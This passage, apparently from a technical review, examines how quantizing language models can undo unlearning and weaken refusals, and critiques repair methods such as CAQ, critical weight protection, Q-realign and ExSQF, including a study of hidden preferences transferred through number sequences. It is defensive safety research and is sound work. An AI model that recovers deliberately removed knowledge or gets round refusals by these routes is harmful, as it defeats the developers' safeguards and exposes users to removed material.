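| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
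| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

A model that was never trained on the books still scores about 14, because some continuations are easy to guess. At full precision and at 8 bits, all four unlearned models score as if they had never been trained on the books. At 4 bits, three of them score much closer to the original model. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave nearly the same results as simple rounding, so the problem also occurs with more sophisticated quantizers. A later table in the paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for the full-precision model unlearned with gradient ascent and a drift penalty, but both tables give the same 4-bit score, and the rise from full precision to 4 bits is still large.

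Zhang and colleagues report that quantization raises the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that models retain from 21 to 83 percent. The two percentages seem to use different baselines. In their example, retention rises from 13 to 89 percent, but the 89 comes from dividing the 4-bit score of 75.6 by the quantized original model's 85.3. Dividing by the full-precision original's 99.8 would give 76. If the full-precision original is the baseline throughout, the scores for exact text and factual knowledge in their main table average 23 percent before quantization and 62 percent after, which is still a serious failure but a smaller one than they report.

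Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a different summary for the news articles, from about 13 to 54 percent. These percentages match the exact-text scores that Zhang and colleagues had already published, so they are not a replication. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) provides a more independent check and reports the same pattern on Llama-2-7B, with the worst losses at 4 bits and 8-bit builds closer to full precision.

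Unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding erases these changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.65. On a 4-bit grid with points 0.2 apart, both values round to 0.6, so the quantized build gets the same weight it would have had without unlearning. An 8-bit grid over the same range would keep the two values distinct. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes concentrating larger changes in a few layers so that more survive rounding.

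The models' scores on knowledge they were meant to keep support this explanation. Gradient ascent with a drift penalty reduced that score on the books from 66.9 to 33.7. At 4 bits it rose to 51.3, almost the same as the quantized original's 50.5. Rounding apparently undid the side effects of unlearning along with the unlearning itself, so a developer who checked only general usefulness would have seen an improvement.

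### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed a fix that makes larger changes to selected parts of the model. It lowered the 4-bit build's exact-text score from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with a drift penalty, close to the score of the model never trained on the books. But the score for knowledge worth keeping fell from 51.3 to 35.5. With the other safeguard, the fix reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

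Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and leave most layers alone. The table compares the two fixes on the news articles, with gradient ascent plus a drift penalty as the unlearning method. All the models are 4-bit.

| Model | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no fix | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' fix | 34.6 | 32.5 |
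| Wang and colleagues' fix | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Never trained on the articles | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both fixes bring forgetting to about the level of a model that never saw the articles. The newer fix preserves more of everything else, but it still falls 7.6 points short of that model. It also works less well with other quantizers. Scores on the knowledge meant to be forgotten are 36.9 after AWQ and 37.9 after GPTQ.

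Other recent unlearning methods also seem to remain effective after quantization. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the exact-text score after 4-bit quantization was 5.8 on the news articles and 0.9 on the books, both below the scores of models that had never seen those texts. *KUDA* (2026) tests hazardous knowledge, which matters more for safety than novels do. It reports that quantizing the unlearned models made them no better at using such knowledge, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced their general ability.

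The failure also does not appear in every test of the older methods. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) analysed about 400 unlearned versions of a one-billion-weight model that had learned facts about fictional people. Overlap with the removed answers showed no distinctive jump after 4-bit quantization, but measures that try to detect whether a text was in the training data were much less stable. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) covers 150 unlearned models, and in many of them some overlap scores fell after quantization.

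Whether removed material returns depends on the unlearning method, the model and the measure, much as changes in refusal do. The largest rises here, of more than 60 points on the Harry Potter text, are much larger than most of the refusal losses that researchers have tied to quantization alone. A developer who has removed something from a model would need to prompt the 4-bit build for it directly and check for exact text as well as facts.

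## Contrastive alignment quantization: adding safety to the compression objective

The unlearning fixes prepare a model before compression, and Q-resafe repairs it afterwards. Wee and colleagues instead change the objective that the quantizer minimizes during compression. They object that reconstruction error measures only the size of a change in the output. Replacing one synonym with another can therefore add as much error as replacing "I cannot" with "Sure".

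Contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ) adds a term to the compression objective that rewards the quantized model for predicting differently from the base model, which has had no safety training. Earlier versions of the paper called the method alignment-aware quantization.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ recovers about half of the safety score that the best standard method loses at W4A4. But that score comes from a multiple-choice test, and the gains on the four other models are all below one point.

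### Reshaping a layer before rounding it

CAQ belongs to a family of methods that transform a layer's weights and inputs before rounding them. For any invertible matrix T,

Y = WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

where W holds the weights, X the inputs and Y the output. The inverse T⁻¹ cancels T, so the full-precision output stays exactly the same. The rounded output does change, because the quantizer now rounds WT and T⁻¹X instead of W and X.

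Suppose a layer has two weights, both 0.5, and its inputs are 20 and 1, so the exact output is 10.5. A 4-bit grid with seven steps on each side of zero needs steps of about 2.86 to cover the input of 20. The input of 1 then rounds to zero, and the output is 10. Now suppose T multiplies the first weight by 4 and T⁻¹ divides the first input by 4. The weights become 2 and 0.5 and the inputs become 5 and 1, which leaves the exact output unchanged. The input steps shrink to about 0.71, so the second input rounds to 0.71 instead of zero. The weights now need a coarser grid, which rounds 0.5 to 0.57, but the output is 10.41, much closer to 10.5.

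AWQ's scaling of important weights is a simple case of this. Other methods use rotations, which spread one large value over many entries. Wee and colleagues build on OSTQuant, which learns both scalings and rotations from calibration data. Like OSTQuant, CAQ adjusts only these transformations. It then merges them into the weights, and GPTQ does the final rounding. CAQ took 26 minutes to optimize Llama-2-7B on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished build runs just as fast.

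Because T has no effect at full precision, CAQ can only influence which rounding errors remain and cannot train the model to refuse anything new. The printed algorithm rounds the model only after optimization finishes. T could not affect the loss if this were the case, so the software presumably simulates rounding during optimization.

### The loss and its two token sets

For each stretch of calibration text x, the method compares three sets of next-token probabilities: p_FT from the aligned (fine-tuned) model, p_PT from the pre-trained base model, and p_Q from the quantized build. It also selects two sets of k tokens, with k = 500:

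- S_top contains the tokens to which the aligned model gives the highest probability.
- S_diff contains the tokens with the largest |p_FT − p_PT|, where the aligned and base models differ most.

Within each set, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where y runs over the tokens in the set. This is zero if p and q are identical, and it is large if q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The loss is

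L = KL_top − α × KL_cont

Here KL_top is KL(p_FT‖p_Q) over S_top, which is small when the build matches the aligned model. KL_cont is KL(p_PT‖p_Q) over S_diff, which is large when the build differs from the base model. Both are averaged over the calibration text. The constant α weights the subtracted term, and Wee and colleagues set it to 0.75. Without that term, their results on Llama-3.1-8B are identical to OSTQuant's, so a comparison with OSTQuant isolates the term's effect.

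This example uses an invented vocabulary of four tokens, with k = 2, and a model about to answer a harmful request. The table gives the probability of each opening token in the two reference models and two possible builds.

| Next token | Aligned model | Base model | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I cannot") | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "That" | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
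| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| "What" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

S_top contains "I" and "That". Both builds keep them in the same ratio as the aligned model, so KL_top is zero for both. S_diff contains "I" and "Sure", for which the base model's rescaled probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82. Build A's are 0.66 and 0.34, so its KL_cont is 0.48 and its loss is −0.36. Build B's are 0.87 and 0.13, so its KL_cont is 1.24 and its loss is −0.93. CAQ would therefore choose B, which rarely opens with "Sure". Minimizing the total squared error in the four probabilities would instead select A (0.040, compared with 0.058 for B).

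### Why the subtracted term can destabilize training

In the same example, a perfect copy of the aligned model would have a loss of −0.86. That is worse than build B's −0.93, even though B gives "What" five times its original probability. The loss can therefore reward a build for moving further from the base model than the aligned model did.

Wee and colleagues claim in an appendix that a simpler version of the loss, with α = 1 and no token sets, reaches its minimum when the build matches the aligned model exactly. Their own algebra contradicts this. Apart from a constant, that loss equals

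−Σ (p_FT(y) − p_PT(y)) log p_Q(y)

The base model assigns "Sure" a higher probability than the aligned model does, so the bracket is negative. As p_Q("Sure") approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the loss. An optimizer can therefore keep lowering the loss by suppressing such tokens while the model's other predictions deteriorate.

A smaller α makes this less likely. Without token sets, the problem arises only for tokens whose base probability is more than 1/α times their aligned probability. The base probability has to be more than ten times as high at α = 0.1, but only more than a third higher at α = 0.75. The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern. In the table, "safety" is the score on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions.

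| α | Perplexity, all tokens | Safety, all tokens | Perplexity, CAQ's token sets | Safety, CAQ's token sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 58.4 | 8.28 | 58.6 |
| 0.20 | 8.42 | 58.5 | 8.31 | 58.7 |
| 0.50 | 8.86 | 59.1 | 8.40 | 58.1 |
| 0.75 | 10.68 | 59.7 | 8.41 | 60.1 |
| 1.00 | 69,031 | 55.7 | 8.43 | 59.0 |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Restricting the subtracted term to 500 of them prevents the optimizer from lowering the loss by suppressing thousands of unlikely tokens. The choice of tokens also matters, since perplexity at α = 1 rose to 210,176 when Wee and colleagues chose them by probability. They argue that tokens on which the two models agree add noise to the gradient without carrying information about alignment. Choosing tokens by how much the models differ excludes those tokens.

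The token sets do not solve the problem in principle. In the four-token example, "Sure" belongs to S_diff but not to S_top, so a build could push its probability to zero without a penalty from KL_top. CAQ probably stays stable in practice partly because it can adjust only the rounding errors.

### Results with 4-bit weights and activations

Wee and colleagues tested five chat models, all at W4A4. The table covers three of them and compares CAQ with OSTQuant, the strongest of the standard methods.

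| Model | Safety, base | Safety, original chat model | Safety, OSTQuant | Safety, CAQ | Perplexity, OSTQuant | Perplexity, CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 8.29 | 8.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 7.28 | 7.56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 8.18 | 8.23 |

On Mistral-7B, the safety score was 57.8 with CAQ and 57.1 with OSTQuant. On Llama-2-13B, both methods scored between 55 and 56, as did the original model. General ability changed little. Relative to OSTQuant, average accuracy on 11 ordinary benchmarks rose by 0.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 1.1 points on Llama-2-7B.

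The gain of 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B probably overstates the benefit, because α = 0.75 and k = 500 were also the settings that scored highest on SafetyBench for that model. At the other four values of α, the gain over OSTQuant was between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The score did not rise steadily with k, falling from 58.4 at 10 tokens to 57.4 at 50 before reaching 60.1 at 500. If a small adjustment to the settings can change the score by a point, the gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral could easily be noise.

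Most of the recovered safety comes from methods with no safety term in their objective. At W4A4, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 36.6 with plain GPTQ and 57.5 with OSTQuant. Among the standard methods Wee and colleagues tested on this model, those with much lower perplexity also scored much higher on safety, although the paper describes the two as decoupled. CAQ is the exception, with a better safety score than OSTQuant at slightly higher perplexity.

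### Multiple-choice answers and refusals

Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama scored as well on SafetyBench as the original, so a build could gain 2.6 points on that benchmark without refusing any more requests.

The results by category are not clear evidence of refusal either. Wee and colleagues write that CAQ helps most where safety training has the most direct effect, such as on offensive content and illegal activities. On Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over OSTQuant was 1.2 points for offensive content and 2.8 for illegal activities, but 8.4 for privacy and property, which accounts for about two fifths of the total gain. On Llama-2-7B, the score for illegal activities fell by 0.2 points.

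The latest version of the paper includes one test of open-ended answers. Wee and colleagues ran AdvBench attacks on Qwen2-7B and report that CAQ gave the best combination of attack resistance and SafetyBench score, though they present the attack results only as a chart. This is the most relevant evidence for the method, but CAQ gained only 0.3 points on SafetyBench with this model. They report no such test for Llama-3.1-8B, where CAQ seemed to help most. They also do not measure over-refusal, which matters because the loss can reward a build for moving past the aligned model.

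### Whether compression pulls a model back toward its base

CAQ assumes that quantization makes an aligned model behave more like its base, but Wee and colleagues' results support this only weakly. OSTQuant's scores fall between those of the base and the aligned model, but general damage could lower them in the same way. Round-to-nearest and GPTQ, which are cruder methods, score far below the base. They left all five models with safety scores between 35 and 39, regardless of how well the originals had done, which looks more like guessing than a return to earlier behaviour.

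Kaya's results are also hard to explain as a return to the base model, because the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original. Kaya also made builds with the sign of every rounding error reversed. In Llama, the 10.3-point fall in compliance became a 3.7-point rise. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 6.2-point rise in harmful replies after a forced start became a 3.0-point fall. Neither reversed shift is statistically significant alone, but each differs clearly from the shift in the real build. This is encouraging for CAQ in one respect, because if the direction of the rounding error affects refusal, a quantizer might be able to choose errors that preserve refusal, whether or not moving away from the base model is the right goal.

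In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) studied what happens to the changes made by fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that was told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal with a probability of 53 to 56 percent, compared with about 17 percent for models trained on neutral sequences. This kind of hidden transfer is called subliminal learning.

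They then compressed the models with two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors were almost equal in size. HQQ raised the panda probability to between 61 and 67 percent, and NF4 lowered it to between 28 and 30 percent. A simple loss of fine-tuning cannot explain both results, because the probability moved in opposite directions and both quantizers preserved over 99 percent of the weight difference between the trained model and its base.

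The 99 percent figure is an average, so many individual changes may still disappear. Suppose fine-tuning moves 20 weights by 0.01 each, and the grid points are 0.2 apart. Typically, 19 of the weights would round to the same values as before and one would jump by 0.2. The total change is still 0.2, so by Masud and Shefa's measure, the fine-tuning would be fully preserved. Their finding is therefore compatible with the evidence that rounding can erase unlearning.

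The panda preference may also be a poor model of refusal. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly expressed the preference, the panda probability stayed between 50 and 53 percent under both quantizers. Safety training usually includes explicit examples of refusals, so refusal may be closer to this more stable case.

### Different from the base is not the same as safe

A chat model differs from its base in instruction following, style and formatting as well as safety. CAQ finds these differences using 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful requests, so the tokens in S_diff probably reflect style and confidence more than refusal. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B also predicts this kind of text better than the chat version (perplexity of 6.14 versus 7.23). Moving a build away from the base may therefore make it slightly worse at ordinary prediction, which would fit CAQ's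 higher perplexity.

CAQ improved Mistral and Llama-2-7B by almost the same amount, 0.7 and 0.8 points, although Mistral's developer gave it no explicit safety training, according to Wee and colleagues. If CAQ worked mainly by preserving safety training, it should have helped Mistral less. It more likely preserves instruction training in general, though gains this small are weak evidence.

Sometimes the base is the safer model by this measure. Mistral's base scored 60.4 on mental-health questions, and its chat version scored 57.3. Qwen2-7B's base was ahead by 1.1 points on physical health. On those questions, a build that moved away from the base could become less safe.

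### What a rule requiring the method would run into

Anyone using CAQ needs the base model as well as the chat model. Many developers of open models publish both, but if a developer releases only the chat model, other people who want to quantize it have no reference. Wee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work might generate contrasting examples from the chat model alone. Someone compressing a model for a small computer would also have to obtain predictions from two full-precision models.

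A rule requiring CAQ would also have to specify its settings. With α close to zero, CAQ is nearly the same as OSTQuant, so a quantizer could follow the required procedure while doing almost nothing for safety. Fixing α at 0.75 would prevent this, but that value comes from tests on one model.

The evidence also covers only some of the quantized models people run. Wee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and only at W4A4. They leave weight-only quantization, which includes the usual AWQ and GGUF builds, to future work. A rule requiring CAQ or something like it for those builds would have no direct evidence to support it. Naming only CAQ would also exclude alternatives such as *Q-realign*.

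Even at W4A4, the requirement might rarely change which builds are acceptable. If a regulator applied a 5-point limit to the average SafetyBench scores, CAQ would pass on all five models, while OSTQuant would pass on four and miss the limit by 0.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B. A quantizer trying to meet such a limit would have some reason to try CAQ, but a regulator would still need to test whether the finished build refuses harmful requests to know whether CAQ had worked.

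## Protecting critical weights and realigning fine-tuned models

Whereas CAQ steers the rounding errors, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto avoid some of them by keeping the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 (*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*). Two other methods deal with fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals with or without compression. Q-realign restores refusals while compressing a fine-tuned model, and ExSQF is for models compressed before fine-tuning.

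All three methods have large reported gains. But the protected build uses more memory than an ordinary 8-bit build, which hardly needs protection. Q-realign also works best at 8 bits. The case for ExSQF rests on a claim about quantized models that other experiments only partly support.

### Scoring weights for safety and fairness

Q-resafe can also keep high-scoring weights at 16 bits, but its score may pick out weights that matter for any kind of text. Al Hakim and colleagues subtract this general importance:

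SafeScore(w) = I_safe(w) − β × I_gen(w)

To compute each I, the method finds how fast the model's error changes with the weight w on each example (the gradient), squares that rate, and averages the squares over all the examples. I_safe uses harmful requests from AdvBench, and I_gen uses ordinary instructions. The constant β is 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose a weight has gradients of 0.3 and −0.1 on two harmful requests, and 0.1 on each of two ordinary ones. Its score is its mean squared gradient on the harmful requests minus that on the ordinary ones, or 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Another weight has gradients of 0.4 on both harmful requests and 0.5 on both ordinary ones, so its score is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The second weight has more effect on replies to harmful requests, but it ranks lower because it affects ordinary replies even more. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score does not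 distinguish a weight that supports refusing from one that supports complying.

The fairness score has the same form, but it measures error as the gap between how well the model predicts a stereotyped sentence and how well it predicts the opposite one. The method adds the two scores, keeps the top 60 percent of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest with AWQ. It uses 128 examples from each data set and needs no retraining.

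### Larger losses in Korean and Arabic

Most of the studies so far tested models only in English. Al Hakim and colleagues used MultiJail, which has 315 unsafe prompts in each language, and ran each prompt three times. A judge model labelled the replies safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and language | Original | LLM.int8(), 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | AWQ with protection |
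|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
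| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

With GPTQ, the three models lost an average of 1.4 points in English, 7.4 in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic. All six unprotected 4-bit builds lost less than 5 points in English, but five of them lost more than 5 in Korean or Arabic. A company that set a 5-point limit on losses and tested only English prompts would approve all six.

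A drop in percentage points can also understate the change. The GPTQ build of Llama lost only 8.4 points in Korean, but that was more than half of the original model's few safe replies. Some of the lost replies may have become nonsense rather than harmful answers, since the judge labeled invalid replies separately.

Al Hakim and colleagues point out that developers often do less safety training in other languages, so refusals in those languages may be easier to disturb. That explanation fits the Llama results, but Qwen started at over 80 percent in all three languages and still lost 7 to 9 points in Korean and Arabic under GPTQ. Another possible reason is the calibration text. If it is mostly English, GPTQ would do little to limit errors that show up only in Korean. Calibrating on Korean and Arabic text would test this.

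### Static and dynamic quantization

Static quantization methods fix their scales in advance, while dynamic methods compute activation scales from each input. Al Hakim and colleagues count GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant as static, and LLM.int8() and FP8 as dynamic. They conclude that dynamic methods preserve safety and fairness better.

The number of bits explains most of this difference. Both dynamic methods use 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ use 4 and do not round activations. SmoothQuant is a useful comparison because it is static but also uses 8 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that it was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

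Gemma, however, produced only irrelevant or invalid text after quantization with SmoothQuant. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute this to sudden spikes in the activations, which can break a method that rounds them. The broken model also had an attack success rate of 100 percent on two benchmarks, so the benchmarks' classifiers evidently counted nonsense as harmful, whereas in other studies broken models looked safer than they were.

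### What the other benchmarks add

Chen and colleagues found that AWQ made models much easier to attack by changing the sampling settings, with a gap of 7.5 points on Gemma-7B at a single setting. In one of their English tests, Al Hakim and colleagues generated replies to 300 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings and kept the reply to each request that a scoring model rated worst. AWQ lowered the attack success rate by 0.7 points on Gemma and on Llama, and raised it by 1.3 points on Qwen. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, but the result is a reason to doubt that 4-bit AWQ alone does as much damage as Chen and colleagues reported.

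The results also cast more doubt on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that provides most of the evidence for CAQ. Quantizing Llama with GPTQ cut its SafetyBench score from 76.5 to 34.7. But the share of harmful requests it answered on the Do-Not-Answer benchmark rose by only 0.6 points, and its general helpfulness score fell by just one point. The quantized model may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format rather than become less safe.

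One fairness test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50 percent as the ideal. Changes in the 4-bit builds ranged from 1.6 points further from the ideal to 0.7 points closer in English, and from 0.6 points further to 1.3 points closer in French. Another test, MBBQ, covers English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. It includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer and scores how far the model's answers lean toward a stereotype, where 1 means that every answer does. Excluding the broken Gemma build, the largest increase in bias was 0.013, in Turkish.

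Al Hakim and colleagues write that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety". This is too strong for fairness, because many of the quantized Qwen builds were fairer than the original by their combined score. Their figures for Jigsaw, a test of whether a model recognizes toxic comments equally well across social groups, also conflict. GPTQ lowers Llama's bias score by 0.002 in the main text but by 0.121 in the appendix.

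### The size of a protected build

With protection, eight of the nine MultiJail scores for AWQ were higher than the original model's, and the ninth was within half a point. For Llama, the share of safe replies was 51 points higher than the original model's in Korean and 57 points higher in Arabic.

These gains are too large for the proposed mechanism to explain. Leaving weights unchanged can bring a build closer to its original, but that doesn't explain why it would become far safer than the original. Rounding the remaining weights may happen to make refusals more likely, or the protected builds may have been run with a different prompt format. Llama's and Qwen's protected scores in Arabic are also identical to three decimal places. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but an error there would not explain the Korean result.

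Another experiment had a similarly puzzling result. When Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the fairness score and protected the weights that matter for general text, the build was less fair than one with every weight rounded, even though 60 percent of the model was intact. This suggests that the choice of weights matters, but it also means that something besides the size of the rounding errors must affect fairness.

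The protected Llama build scored higher than the original on AlpacaEval, so its general helpfulness did not suffer. But the AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests in English and do not test whether the build now refuses harmless questions in Korean.

The protected build needs a lot of memory. It averages 11.2 bits per weight, as does a Q-resafe build with the same share of protected weights. For eight billion weights, that is 11.2 GB before scales, compared with about 8 GB for an 8-bit build. The unprotected LLM.int8() builds stayed within 4 points of their originals in every language, so anyone with enough memory for the protected build could run an ordinary 8-bit one instead.

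Protecting 20 percent of the weights would bring the average down to 6.4 bits, a real saving over 8-bit. When Al Hakim and colleagues tried this on Llama, the quantized model resisted attacks slightly better than the original on two English benchmarks. But plain AWQ had done no damage on either benchmark, so protection had nothing to repair. In the Korean and Arabic tests, where AWQ did cause damage, they protected 60 percent of the weights.

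The protected weights are also scattered through the model, so the file has to record which ones they are, using up to one extra bit per weight. The runtime must also handle both precisions within one layer, and software designed for uniform 4-bit blocks may run much more slowly.

Subtracting general importance does not clearly improve the selection for safety either. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score with Q-resafe's when protecting 60, 40 and 20 percent of Llama's weights. At all three levels, their score did better on the sampling attack and Q-resafe's did better on Do-Not-Answer, always by less than 3 points.

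### How Q-realign separates harmful requests

Critical weight protection tries to preserve the safety a model already has, but a chat model may have little left after a company fine-tunes it on its own data. Tan, Song and colleagues designed *Q-realign* for this case. It uses the compression step to restore refusals that fine-tuning removed.

To investigate the loss of refusals, they first averaged each request's activations over its tokens at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gives one point per request at each layer. In the original model, harmful and harmless requests form distinct groups. They measured separation as the distance between the groups' centres divided by the average distance of the points from their own centre. If the centres are 6 units apart and the points lie 2 units from them on average, the separation is 3. Fine-tuning moved the groups closer together and spread out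 the harmful one, so separation fell in most layers, and it fell further when the training data contained more harmful examples.

This separation seems to affect the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues produced text from the activations of intermediate layers, skipping the later ones. From about layer 20 onward, the original model refused nearly all harmful requests. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful data, the model refused fewer than 20 percent of them even at layer 30.

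Q-realign tries to restore the separation. For each layer of the original model, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between the two groups. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the same probes work for any fine-tuned version of that model. The quantizer then minimizes a different loss for each kind of request:

Harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

Harmful: λ × log(1 + exp(−(u·ĥ + b)))

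Here h stands for the activations, hats mark rounded values, u and b define the probe's boundary, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. The expression u·ĥ + b is positive on the harmful side of the boundary. Moving a harmful request from −2, on the harmless side, to +2 reduces the logarithm from 2.13 to 0.13. The quantizer therefore moves harmful requests back to the harmful side and otherwise preserves the layer's output.

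In each layer, Q-realign can adjust only the scales that shift magnitude between weights and inputs, as in CAQ, and the clipping thresholds that cap the largest weights. Clipping can change what a layer computes even at 8 bits, where rounding alone changes very little. In effect, Q-realign is a light form of retraining that works through the quantizer's settings.

### Results and computing cost

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions mixed with different shares of harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that each version answered harmfully. Lisa changes the training to balance safety against the task. PTST changes only the prompts, leaving out the safety instructions during fine-tuning and putting them back when people use the model.

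| Harmful share of training data | No defence | Lisa | PTST | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 51.0 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 11.0 |

Q-realign had the lowest rate in every row, and average accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 0.7 points lower than with no defence. With 10 percent harmful data, it cut the rate from 67.1 to 4.0 percent on Gemma2-9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. But PTST, which requires no extra computing, achieved most of the improvement on Llama.

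These results are for builds with 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Q-realign's rate at 10 percent harmful data was 13.6 percent, only slightly better than PTST's 15.0 percent at full precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rate was 2.9 percent, but accuracy on the four-option knowledge test fell to 28.4 percent, close to guessing, and Tan and colleagues call the low rate meaningless.

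The compression step took 1.4 hours for the 7-billion-weight model on a workstation graphics processor, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning. The 40-minute figure comes from a faster consumer card. Because Q-realign optimizes one layer at a time, it needed only 7 GB of memory. It uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests for calibration, and nobody has to write safe answers to them. When half the requests were harmful instead of three quarters, the rate rose from 8.7 to 15.8 percent. When all of them were harmful, the model produced incoherent text.

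The probes may also be partly separating two styles of writing, because Tan and colleagues trained them on harmless requests from one collection and harmful requests from another. They might then classify a harmless question as harmful because it resembles the harmful collection. A test of over-refusal would reveal this problem, but measuring harmful replies and task accuracy would not.

Q-realign also raises the question of which model a safety-retention test should treat as the original. If the test uses the full-precision fine-tuned model, which answers 44 percent of harmful requests, an ordinary build that also answers 44 percent will pass. The test would detect the safety lost in fine-tuning only if it compared the build with the earlier, safety-trained model.

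### Fine-tuning after compression

Many people instead compress the model first, so that it fits on a smaller graphics processor, and then train an adapter on top of the rounded weights, as in QLoRA. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* presents Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF) for this situation. The paper argues that quantized models lose more safety than full-precision ones during fine-tuning, and that quantization error causes this in two ways.

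Rounding error changes the model's safety before training begins. An adapter normally starts at zero, so training starts from the rounded weights, and any refusals that rounding removed are already gone. The error then affects training itself, because each step depends on the current weights. A model that starts from rounded weights takes slightly different steps from the original, and the differences can add up.

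Research on full-precision models supports the idea that the path a model's weights take during fine-tuning affects its safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves a model's weights in directions linked to unsafe behaviour. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe replies from 16 to about 5 percent. Neither result shows that rounding makes the path worse.

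ExSQF addresses the initial shift by starting the adapter from a value that combines the quantization error with a projection onto a safety matrix, probably to correct the part of the error that affects safety. For example, if the error in two weights is (0.10, 0.05) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), the part of the error along that direction is (0.06, 0.08). An adapter that starts by cancelling this part leaves an error of (0.04, −0.03), which is at right angles to the safety direction. After fine-tuning, a refinement step corrects the deviations that built up during training.

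According to the abstract, the method restores safety better than any earlier method, including an existing one for full-precision models, with little loss of performance. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

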